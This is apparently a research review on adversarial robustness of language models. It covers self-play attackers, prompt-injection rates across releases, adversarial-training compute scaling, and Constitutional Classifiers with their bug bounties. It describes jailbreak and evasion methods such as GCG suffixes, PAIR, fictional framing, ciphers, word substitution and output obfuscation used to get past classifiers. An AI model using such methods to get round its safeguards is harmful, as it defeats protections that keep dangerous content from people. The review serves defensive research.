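OpenAI ran the cleanest test of whether a better attacker makes a better defender in a smaller experiment on direct injections. It trained defenders against an untrained attacker, an untrained attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. Defenders in the self-play group improved fastest and ended up the most robust, and their robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily. The attacker's success rate during training fluctuated, dropping when the defender learned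 to resist one strategy and recovering when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker was not simply forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones.

For production models, the only evidence is a record of results across releases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of known prompt injections in search results and in the output of other tools. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, calculated from the test's scores.

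| Model | Attack success | Remaining failures removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.7% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.3% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.0% | 70% |

The proportional gains grow from row to row, the opposite of diminishing returns. However, the last row covers two releases, because the card has no score for GPT-5.5. More importantly, the table shows gains per release, not per unit of compute. OpenAI says it trained successive attackers with more compute but doesn't say how much more, so nobody outside the company can calculate a scaling exponent. The models also changed in many other ways, and OpenAI has not published results for a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

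General capability probably doesn't fully explain the models' robustness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, the flagship, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna, the cheapest. If robustness came mainly from capability, Sol should have had the lowest rate.

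Training environments are the least tested of the three. None of OpenAI's published experiments varies the number of environments while keeping everything else the same, so there is no scaling curve for them. The environments determine which attacks GPT-Red can discover, so the case for stronger attackers depends partly on the case for wider coverage, applied to situations rather than prompts.

### How long the training attacks need to be

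If each round of training needs stronger attacks than the last, the time and computation it takes to produce them could cancel the benefit. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) give a theory of how strong the training attacks must be for adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an attacker optimises and adds to the end of a request. Longer suffixes tend to work better but take more memory and time to produce. Fu and colleagues argue that to defend against suffixes of length $M$, a developer needs to train only on suffixes whose length grows as $\sqrt{M}$.

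They proved a result of this kind for a much simpler system, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps. Its prompt contains $N$ worked examples of a linear relationship, each with $d$ input numbers, and it has to predict the answer for a new case. The attacker adds $M$ more examples and may shift each one by a limited distance. After training with $M_{\text{train}}$ altered examples, the model's error against $M_{\text{test}}$ of them is at most

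$$O(d)+O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right)+O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

The attack lengths appear only in the last term, which depends on the fourth power of $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the developer can keep the bound the same by doubling the suffix length used in training.

The proof does not automatically carry over to a real language model. It assumes that the suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt, that the permitted shift grows as $\sqrt{d}$, and that training starts from a particular set of parameters and runs to convergence. It also covers training on an upper bound of the adversarial loss, which is easier to analyse than the loss itself. Because the last term includes a factor of $N^2$, the square-root rule keeps the bound from growing but does not make it small.

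Fu and colleagues therefore trained five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters against GCG, the token-search attack, using suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and tested them with suffixes of up to 120 tokens. Against GCG, attack success rose with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ on every model, with correlations above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success of 120-token ones by at least 30% in all cases. The correlations suggest that attack success rises with test length and falls with training length, but they don't establish the square root, since other ratios with the same pattern would also correlate with attack success.

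Training on shorter suffixes saves a useful but modest amount of time. For Vicuna-7B, training took 13.8 hours with 20-token suffixes, 18.2 hours with 40 and 20.4 hours with 50. By the square-root rule, going from 20 to 40 tokens would protect against suffixes four times as long for about a third more training time. This favours the defender, at least when the attacker can only lengthen the same attack.

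The result is much less favourable when the attacker uses another method. PAIR, the rewriting attack, succeeded 84% of the time on the original Vicuna-7B. Training on 5-token suffixes cut this to 53%, even though PAIR was not used in training. Longer training suffixes kept helping against longer suffix attacks but added almost nothing against PAIR, whose success rate stayed between 42% and 55% up to 50 tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 20% and then stayed between 17% and 26%. The success rate of DeepInception, which hides a request inside layers of fiction, fell to zero on both models once the training suffixes reached 20 tokens.

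### Where the attacker has trained less

GPT-Red is far more flexible than a suffix search, but its training was also uneven. OpenAI says GPT-Red was trained less on images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. GPT-5.6's results are consistent with this. Its resistance to prompt injection rose sharply, but OpenAI found it about as robust as GPT-5.5 against multi-turn jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the versions released in August, again rates them as comparable to their predecessors. OpenAI calls these jailbreak results directional because it is still changing the test.

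The improvement did not visibly spread from injections to jailbreaks. This may be partly because OpenAI used the results of its automated search for jailbreaks to improve the separate safeguards around the model. The search used more than 700,000 GPU hours and looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests.

For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI invested more in the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports better resistance to multi-turn attackers quite different from any it had trained against. This suggests that jailbreak robustness had not reached a ceiling. OpenAI credits new training techniques but doesn't say how much of the improvement came from stronger automated attackers, which weakens the result as evidence for self-play.

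The attacker and defender may also share blind spots, which are harder to detect. GPT-Red was developed from GPT-5.5, and the models it protects come from the same company and line of development. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the attacker sometimes produces. If GPT-Red never tries a certain kind of attack, the defender never trains on it, and tests run by GPT-Red don't count it as a failure. The rules of the environments also limit which attacks GPT-Red can try. When it could alter only one tool response, for instance, it lacked options available to an outsider who controls both an email and a web page. OpenAI concedes that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red has not found.

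Gray Swan, an outside firm that looks for security weaknesses in AI systems, tested both models against 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions.

| Indirect prompt injection test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, success per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | 18-fold |
| Gray Swan, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | 3-fold |

The two rows' different definitions of attack success do not explain the gap. If all 15 attempts had the same independent chance of success, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, still less than a fourfold reduction. Astra therefore improved much more against the attacker that OpenAI trains with than against attacks from elsewhere. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but Gray Swan's attacks may also include more of the hardest scenarios. The Astra version in Gray Swan's test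 also had safeguards enabled, which may account for some of its improvement.

GPT-Red searches for new attacks against each new model, as Rainbow Teaming did in its second run, so the 0.21% is more informative than a replay of old prompts. But OpenAI measured it with the evaluations it had introduced for GPT-5.6. An attacker trained against Astra itself might do much better, and its success rate would be a more direct test of whether self-play is still improving robustness. Even so, a threefold reduction on outside attacks between two models released eight weeks apart makes it unlikely that robustness has already stopped improving.

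## The case that attackers gain more than defenders from added compute

Tests like OpenAI's limit the attacker to a fixed amount of effort, such as one query or 15 attempts. Attackers can respond to a more robust model by using more compute, but these tests do not measure how much more they would need. Howe and colleagues measured both sides' compute on small open models, and their results are the main evidence that extra compute helps attackers more than defenders when model size stays the same.

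### The models, tasks and attacks

To isolate the effect of size, Howe and colleagues used Pythia, a family of ten open models that differ in little else and were all trained on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. They repeated part of the work on Qwen2.5, a more capable family, using models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 comparison is less clean because the developers did not release the training data and trained the models further in several stages.

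In six of the seven tasks, the model picks one of two labels. It decides whether an email is spam, whether a film review is positive, which of two conversations is more helpful, which of two is more harmless, whether two passwords match, or which of two words is longer. An attack succeeds when it turns a correct label into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Even the smallest Pythia model labels 98% of emails correctly, so researchers can compare models across three orders of magnitude in size.

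The seventh task tests whether Qwen2.5's chat models keep refusing harmful questions from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. Only the models with 3 billion parameters or more refused over 90% of the questions before any attack, so this task covers a much narrower range of sizes.

All three attacks add a string of tokens to the end of the prompt. RandomToken, the baseline, tries random strings until one works or its budget runs out. GCG uses the model's gradients to pick promising replacements for the tokens in its string. BEAST needs no gradients. It builds its string one token at a time, keeping the best few candidates at each step. Each attack becomes stronger when it runs for more iterations, so the researchers could vary the attacker's compute directly.

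GCG is a demanding test because it needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders attacking a closed model do not have, and because Howe and colleagues ran it separately on every input instead of looking for one string that works on many.

### Gains on both sides

From the fourth round of the training loop on, 800 of the 1,000 training examples come from the pool of attacked ones, favoring recent attacks and ones the model handles badly. The search also gets stronger, from 8 iterations of GCG at the start of training to 64 at the end. Howe and colleagues found this necessary because, in later rounds, the model resisted attacks of fixed strength so well that it was hard to find anything to train on. They tested with 128 iterations, twice the maximum used in training.

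On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. The pool held only 1,000 attacked examples by then. Further rounds brought the rate below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Attackers also got a dependable return on their compute. Howe and colleagues describe it with a relationship between attack success $A$ and the compute $a$ that the attacker uses on each input:

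$$\frac{A}{1-A} = K\,a^{g}$$

The left side is the odds of success, and $K$ and $g$ are constants for a given model and attack. When success is rare, the odds almost equal the success rate, so the success rate grows in proportion to $a^{g}$. When the success rate is close to 100%, the failure rate shrinks as a power of $a$.

Adversarial training lowers this curve but doesn't flatten it. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute per email succeeded about half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it. Against the adversarially trained models, the success rate still rose smoothly as the attack ran longer.

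### The price of making attacks more expensive

Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by plotting a curve for each model size. Each point represents a copy of the model saved during adversarial training. The horizontal axis shows the compute used for that training so far, including the search for attacks. The vertical axis shows the compute an attacker needs per input to succeed on 2% of inputs. Both axes are logarithmic and measure compute as a fraction of the model's pretraining compute.

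If a curve has slope $s$, then the attack compute $a$ needed for 2% success grows with defence compute $d$ as

$$a \propto d^{\,s}$$

At a slope of 1, neither side gains an advantage. At a slope of 0.5, a defender who quadruples its compute forces the attacker only to double its own, since $4^{0.5}=2$. The table shows this calculation for four hypothetical slopes.

| Slope | Rise in attack cost when defence compute quadruples | Defence compute needed to make attacks 10 times as costly |
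|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 10 times as much |
| 0.8 | 3 times | 18 times as much |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 100 times as much |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | about 2,150 times as much |

Howe and colleagues found slopes below 1 at every model size they studied. Their appendix has similar plots for film reviews and for Qwen2.5 on the spam and harmlessness tasks, and they note that the slope is even worse for the defender when the attack differs from the one used in training. But they don't give the slopes as numbers, so readers can tell which side has the advantage but not how large it is. The table shows how much the size of the advantage matters.

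A slope below 1 also means attack success rises when both sides increase their compute at the same rate. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and $g$ is 1. Each time both sides double their compute, the odds of a successful attack grow by a factor of $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4. Ten such doublings would raise attack success from 2% to about 40%, even though the defender would be using about a thousand times as much compute.

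The individual slopes are probably imprecise because the tests used 500 inputs. Success on 2% of them means about ten altered labels, so a few chance results could noticeably move a point. Chance is much less likely to push the slopes of so many models in the same direction.

The training schedule may account for part of the result. Each iteration of GCG tests 128 candidate strings, so finding the attacks takes far more compute than training on them. Because the search grows from 8 to 64 iterations during training, the second half of a run uses more than twice as much search compute as the first. A schedule that used less search compute might produce a steeper curve, although the model might also learn less from weaker attacks.

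The kind of effort the attacker adds also matters. Fu and colleagues' results favour the defender when the attacker uses longer suffixes, but Howe and colleagues kept GCG's string at ten tokens and let the attacker search for longer. The two findings are compatible, and a real attacker can choose whichever works better.

### Whether larger models change the balance

Without adversarial training, larger models are only sometimes harder to attack. GCG flipped almost all of the smallest Pythia model's labels on film reviews, but less than 20% of the largest model's. On the spam task, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and on the word-length task size made no difference. *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness* (Howe, 2024), an earlier workshop paper from the same project, also reported little or no benefit from size without a defence.

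With adversarial training, larger models need fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still need more compute in total, because each step of searching and training uses more.

On the plot of attack and defence compute, the curves for larger models lie higher and further to the left. When defenders spend the same fraction of pretraining compute, attacking a larger model takes a larger fraction. This is a real change in the balance, because dividing both sides' compute by the same number would only move a point along a line of slope 1, leaving their ratio unchanged.

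Howe and colleagues conclude that defence might have the advantage in the long run. They think this depends on whether larger models and more training keep moving the curves up and to the left, not on the slope of any one curve. If the curves keep moving this way, attacking a sufficiently large model would eventually take more compute than defending it.

Their own results support a more limited version of this. They write that adversarial training becomes more effective as models grow, but report that large and small models benefit from it proportionally. Larger models that start with an advantage keep it but don't extend it. Size therefore seems to raise the curve without making it steeper, and a developer that stops enlarging its model and only adds adversarial training again faces a slope below 1.

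### A preregistered estimate

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, estimated how fast the cost of defence grows with model size. The paper defines a burden $B$, the effort needed to bring a model with $N$ parameters to a fixed safety target, and assumes that it follows a power law:

$$B(N) = k\,N^{\alpha}$$

All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute is proportional to $N$. As models grow, defence takes a shrinking share of pretraining compute if $\alpha$ is below 1 and a growing share if $\alpha$ is above 1.

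Canale publicly registered the method and decision rule before looking at any outcomes, then applied them to data that Howe and colleagues had released. Registration matters because an analyst who can choose the target, task and fitting method after seeing the results can often find the trend they hoped for.

The main experiment used the spam task and eight Pythia models of 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs per model. All 16 runs met the target, which was to reduce the success rate of 128-iteration GCG to 10% and keep it there at the next test, while losing no more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

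The defence compute needed grew with model size $N$ as $N^{0.60}$, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest model was about 350 times the size of the smallest but needed only about 33 times as much defence compute. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute.

The number of training examples needed fell as $N^{-0.42}$. This agrees well with the compute result, because the compute per example is roughly proportional to $N$, and $N \times N^{-0.42}$ is $N^{0.58}$. Changing the target to 5% or 20%, or testing with 32 or 64 iterations of GCG, gave exponents between 0.47 and 0.58. The other tasks Canale analysed also gave exponents below 1.

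| Task | Exponent for defence compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Password matching | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

This is good evidence that, for these models and this attack, larger models need relatively less compute to reach a fixed level of robustness. The exponent may be too low, though, because the training schedule changed with size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for five, and the attacks strengthened more slowly in the longer runs, which probably inflated the compute measured for the small models. The four smallest models shared a schedule, but the interval for those alone is −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to be conclusive.

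An exponent measured on small models can also be too low for larger ones. Suppose the burden has two parts, one growing as $N^{0.5}$ and the other as $N^{1.2}$, and the second is a hundred times smaller in the smallest model. The second part overtakes the first only in models about 700 times as large, beyond the range of these data. Canale proves that a power law fitted to any such sum will underestimate the burden for larger models. The spam data bend slightly upward, but the bend could be due to chance ($p = 0.06$).

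The exponent also depends on the training method. Models trained against RandomToken instead of GCG did not reach the 10% target against GCG at any size. The lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%.

### Why a fixed target does not settle the race

Canale's exponent describes the compute needed to resist one attack of fixed strength, but a real attacker can run the search for longer. For the model with 2.6 billion parameters, holding 128 iterations of GCG to 10% success took about 0.03% of pretraining compute. If attackers quadruple their iterations and the slope is 0.5, the developer needs 16 times as much defence compute, or about 0.5% of pretraining, to keep their success at 10%. A second quadrupling raises this to about 8%, and a third raises it above the compute used to pretrain the model.

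With a slope of 0.8, the same three steps would bring the cost to only about 5%. A developer could afford that, so in practice the size of the slope matters more than whether it is below 1.

The slope and the effect of size can be combined in one formula. Let $\tilde a$ and $\tilde d$ be attack and defence compute as shares of pretraining compute, and suppose that

$$\tilde a = C\,N^{u}\,\tilde d^{\,s}$$

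where $C$ is a constant and $u$ measures how much size helps the defender. Canale found that, for a fixed attack, the necessary $\tilde d$ falls as $N^{-0.40}$. This requires $u = 0.4s$, which is 0.2 if the slope is 0.5.

If a developer keeps the same model and spends ten times as much compute on defence, attacks need only about 3 times as much compute. If the developer instead builds a model ten times as large and spends the same share of pretraining compute on defence, defence compute again rises tenfold, but attacks need about 16 times as much. Attackers can therefore have the advantage at every model size while defenders still gain from making models larger. Pretraining the larger model also takes ten times as much compute, which few developers would spend for robustness alone, though many will for capability.

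The same formula suggests that attacks will not need more compute than defence any time soon. Howe and colleagues' spam plot shows defence using roughly $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ of pretraining compute and an attack on a single input using roughly $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$, a gap of at least about a hundredfold. At a slope of 0.5, each tenfold increase in model size narrows the gap by a factor of 1.6, so closing a hundredfold gap would take ten such increases. Even at a slope close to 1 it would take five, which means going from billions of parameters to hundreds of trillions. These figures are rough because they combine a 10% target with a plot drawn for 2%, but more exact ones would probably still put the crossover far off.

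Defence can be worthwhile long before that point. One training run protects a model against every attacker, and each attack only has to cost more than it is worth to the attacker. The models in these experiments are still poorly protected by that standard. A millionth of the pretraining compute of the 6.7-billion-parameter model is about $10^{16}$ arithmetic operations, which one modern data-centre processor can perform in under a minute. At a 2% success rate, an attacker who can choose among many inputs would need to try about 50, on average, to succeed once.

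Howe and colleagues point out that larger models are also more tempting targets, because a jailbreak gives access to more capability. A developer who relies on model size for robustness may therefore face attackers willing to spend more.

### From small classifiers to chatbots

The slope has been measured only on classifiers. Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5's chat models on the harmful questions and found that larger models resisted better, but the researchers did not adversarially train those models themselves. They think the larger models did better because Qwen's developers had already given the models safety training, and larger models learn more from each example of it.

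It is unclear whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage with a chatbot. Chatbots could be harder to attack than spam classifiers, because the attacker needs a useful answer rather than just a wrong label. But a chatbot's attacker can rephrase the request or build up to it over a conversation, while the attackers in these experiments could only insert a short string.

The models were also small. The curves stop at 6.7 billion parameters for the spam task and 2.6 billion for film reviews, so any claim about the largest current models extrapolates well beyond the data. Some attacks may become more effective as models grow. Howe and colleagues cite many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour and often works better on larger models that can read longer prompts. Testing classifiers with ten-token attack strings cannot detect this kind of weakness.

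GCG also uses a lot of compute to find training examples. Methods that perturb a model's internal vectors, as CAT does, avoid testing 128 strings at every step, and Howe and colleagues suggest that such a method could change the slopes in the defender's favour. However, a search that used a tenth of the compute throughout training would shift the curve to the left without changing its slope. At a slope of 0.5, attacks would then need about 3 times as much compute for the same amount of defence compute, but this gain would happen only once. To change the slope, the saving would have to grow as training continues, and nobody has yet published a comparison that tests whether it does.

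The results apply most directly to guard classifiers, which also label text and which attackers also try to fool. Developers usually place a guard classifier around a model that has had its own safety training, so an attacker has to defeat both. Howe and colleagues tested each classifier alone and leave combinations of defences to future work.

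## The case for separate classifiers and fast patches

A developer can use safety examples to train a separate guard classifier instead of the model that answers users. Retraining a small classifier takes far less work than retraining a large model, and it doesn't change the large model's other abilities. Supporters of this approach expect some attacks to get through and plan to patch the classifier soon after each one appears.

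Anthropic turned to classifiers after fine-tuning models on successful red-team attacks gave disappointing results. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the improvement did not reliably generalise, for example from text to code. They describe this finding as preliminary and give no numbers, so it helps explain their choice but is weak evidence that the choice was right. It is consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that the ReNeLLM attack still succeeded most of the time against models they had trained on varied safety data.

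### How Constitutional Classifiers learn

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules that divides a subject into harmful and harmless categories. The version for chemical weapons lists producing a restricted chemical as harmful, and high-school chemistry and the properties of household products as harmless.

Sharma and colleagues turn these rules into training data using a helpful-only model, which has not been trained to refuse. The model writes queries that span the categories, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a filter removes any accidental refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, wrapping them in known jailbreak styles and combining these changes. They also use automated red teaming, in which the helpful-only model writes new attacks from descriptions of known techniques, and add harmless queries from contractors.

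This recipe relies on wide coverage and generated attacks, as Hu and colleagues and OpenAI do, but it uses the data to train a separate model.

The input classifier reads the user's prompt and gives a verdict. It also blocks attempts to teach the model a secret code, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier, which reads only the answer. The output classifier updates its estimate of harm at every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. After token $i$, its estimate during training is

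$$p_i = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_i) + \omega \max_{j \le i} \sigma(z_j)$$

Here $z_i$ is the classifier's raw score at token $i$, and $\sigma$ converts a score into a probability. Training pushes every $p_i$ toward 1 if the complete answer is harmful and toward 0 if it is harmless. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. When $\omega$ is 0, each token counts separately, which keeps early training stable. Once it reaches 1, the estimate is the highest probability so far. This matches real use, where a single score above the threshold permanently stops the answer.

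The user still sees everything written before the classifier stops an answer. When Sharma and colleagues checked a later version of the classifier on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, it had stopped 1.17% of them only after harmful content was visible.

### The bug bounty

Sharma and colleagues protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype and offered people up to $15,000 per report to break it. They invited 405 participants, of whom about 183 were active. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Based on usage logs, they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

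An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, the best participant's reports together answered six questions. Many of the high scores also came from weaknesses in the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others got the model to give very long answers that happened to match many of the points on the grader's list.

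The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refuses so many requests will block many attacks even if it isn't good at recognising them.

To see which layer was preventing harmful answers, Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the participants' queries against different combinations of safeguards. The table gives the share of queries that drew a harmful answer.

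| Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| The model's own safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

Safety training removed about an eighth of the successes, and the two classifiers removed about 96% of the rest. This is the best published evidence for putting safety data into classifiers, but the comparison favors the classifiers, because Sharma and colleagues built them for exactly the subjects in the test, while Claude's safety training covers every kind of harm. A fair comparison would train Claude and the classifiers on the same synthetic examples. The success rate without safeguards was also only 16%, probably because participants had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the classifiers.

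### A version that could be deployed

For the next system, Sharma and colleagues built both classifiers on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote a much longer list of harmless categories, used more training data and transformations, and narrowed the subject to chemical weapons. They then generated about 10,000 jailbreak prompts by combining known techniques with new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86% of them with only its own safety training and to 4.4% with the classifiers, according to Anthropic's public announcement of the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

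Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. That is about 19 conversations, too few to be statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased the compute needed for each answer by 23.7%.

The 4.4% may be slightly optimistic, because Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset while keeping false alarms within set limits. They had only two thresholds to choose, so the effect is probably small.

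A more serious problem is that the test attacks may not have been new to the output classifier. To test generalisation, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques and transformations absent from the augmentation. Surprisingly, the output classifier did better on these than on the full set. They offer two explanations. The new transformations applied to prompts, which the output classifier never reads, so the answers it judged may have looked much like those in its training data. Some of the new jailbreaks also garbled the model's answers, which may have made them look more suspicious.

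The held-out set was therefore a real test of unseen attacks only for the input classifier. The result is still useful to a developer, since an attacker who disguises only the question gains little against a classifier that reads only the answer. But it is weak evidence about attackers who also disguise the answer.

### What more data and larger classifiers bought

Sharma and colleagues also varied the classifier's size, the amount of training data and the number of transformations. Each time, they measured the share of attacks the classifier caught with false alarms held to fixed limits.

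They compared five classifier sizes, all trained on the same amount of data, and robustness rose consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap between familiar and held-out attacks also narrowed. They report substantial improvements from increasing the training data over six doublings, from 1/64 of the full set to all of it. They also varied the number of transformations, from 1 to 66 for the input classifier and from 0 to 11 for the output classifier. More transformations generally helped, which is a weaker claim than the one they make for size.

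Sharma and colleagues did not fit an exponent or a floor to any of these trends, so their results don't show whether the gains from size, data or transformations level off. This is hard to judge by eye because they plot the share of attacks caught. That share cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten near the top even if every doubling of data keeps halving the misses. A log-log plot of the misses would show whether returns were really diminishing.

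The result for transformations bears most directly on the argument about coverage. Sharma and colleagues ran that experiment with a quarter of the full training data, so the improvement came from greater variety in the examples, not a larger number of them.

Other experiments in the same work show that the kind of data can matter more than the amount. Including examples generated from the harmless categories improved robustness by more than 40%, even though those examples contain no attacks. A classifier that mislabels ordinary chemistry as weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. Training on harmless examples helps the classifier distinguish the two, so the threshold can be lower.

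Automated red-team data improved the prototype, but Sharma and colleagues left it out of the later system because its "benign" examples were so close to the harmful categories that they blurred the boundary. They also warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. A base model with no safety training made a better classifier than a model that had already learned to refuse, probably because a general tendency to refuse conflicts with a narrow definition of harm.

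### The public demonstration

In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the classifiers, to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. By Anthropic's count, the 339 participants who passed at least the first question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge and held more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The successful methods included role play, substituting harmless words for dangerous ones, and using ciphers and encodings to get past the output classifier. Several of these methods disguise the answer, and the held-out set had barely tested that kind of attack.

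The outcome is statistically compatible with that of the bug bounty, though it may seem much worse. If people find universal jailbreaks at random, at a rate of one per 3,700 hours, then 4,720 hours of effort will produce none about 28% of the time. The comparison is rough because the classifiers and the questions differed. Even so, testers who go a few thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak can't tell whether the system is unbreakable or somebody will break it the following week.

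The demonstration was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker without expertise would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. It says that in normal operation it would watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, and would update the classifiers when it found a weakness.

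### Changing the design instead of the data

Anthropic's next system dealt with disguised answers mainly by changing which text the classifier checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses in the earlier approach. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and has the model reassemble them. In output obfuscation, the model disguises its answer so that it may make sense only to someone who has read the question.

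Such attacks leave the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4 normally scores 74% on a set of very hard science questions. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of these attacks, its score fell to 49% under one and 32% under the other. The difference suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce performance even less.

A classifier that reads only the answer will miss some disguised answers, however many it has trained on, because the information it needs is in the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the preceding conversation. They needed no special training data and used their standard input classifier to read both sides.

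The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the remaining changes aimed to reduce compute. A cascade sends all traffic through a first stage that uses little compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate second stage. The first stage doesn't refuse exchanges, so it can raise many false alarms without bothering users.

In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses the numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. At token $t$ its estimate of harm is

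$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of the model's internal activations at that token, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. This takes almost no extra computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier examines the exchange too, and the system decides on a weighted average of the two scores. The combination works well because the probe and the larger classifier tend to make different mistakes.

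The table compares four systems in the order Cunningham and colleagues present them. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the older system | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
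| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The savings in compute are large. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

The final system had about a quarter as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the oldest one, but this gain is uncertain because it is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favourable to the final one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and rewards changed over time.

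Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. As with the bug bounty, this is encouraging but far from conclusive. Cunningham and colleagues note that, for the two-stage cascade without the probe, bounty participants had found no universal jailbreak that gave the full detail of an unguarded model, but experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

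The 0.05% refusal rate is about a third lower than the older design's rate in the table, which was 0.073% of production traffic. Anthropic describes the drop as 87%, but that compares the new rate with the 0.38 percentage points that the original classifiers had added, a figure from a small sample of conversations with a different model.

Cunningham and colleagues credit these improvements to design and to newer underlying models, not to larger datasets. They trained the probe on about a quarter of the available exchanges, and adding more did not improve it. A probe has only one weight for each activation, so it probably runs out of capacity to learn from more examples much sooner than a full language model would. Changing how the probe learned helped more. Averaging its scores over 16 tokens and giving more weight to the tokens where it was most confident of harm each reduced attack success,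 and combining them worked best.

### Patching from a single example

Supporters of fast patches care more about how quickly a classifier improves after its first failure than how well it performs at release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea systematically in *Rapid Response*. They point out that attackers had publicly broken even the best new defences within hours of release, and ask how much a developer could learn from seeing an attack once.

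They used six known attack strategies, including PAIR, ReNeLLM, ciphers, and conversations that gradually build up to a request. For each strategy, they gave the defence one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations that applied the same trick to other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, an open guard classifier, on the imitations and harmless queries, and adjusted its threshold so that it refused no more often than before.

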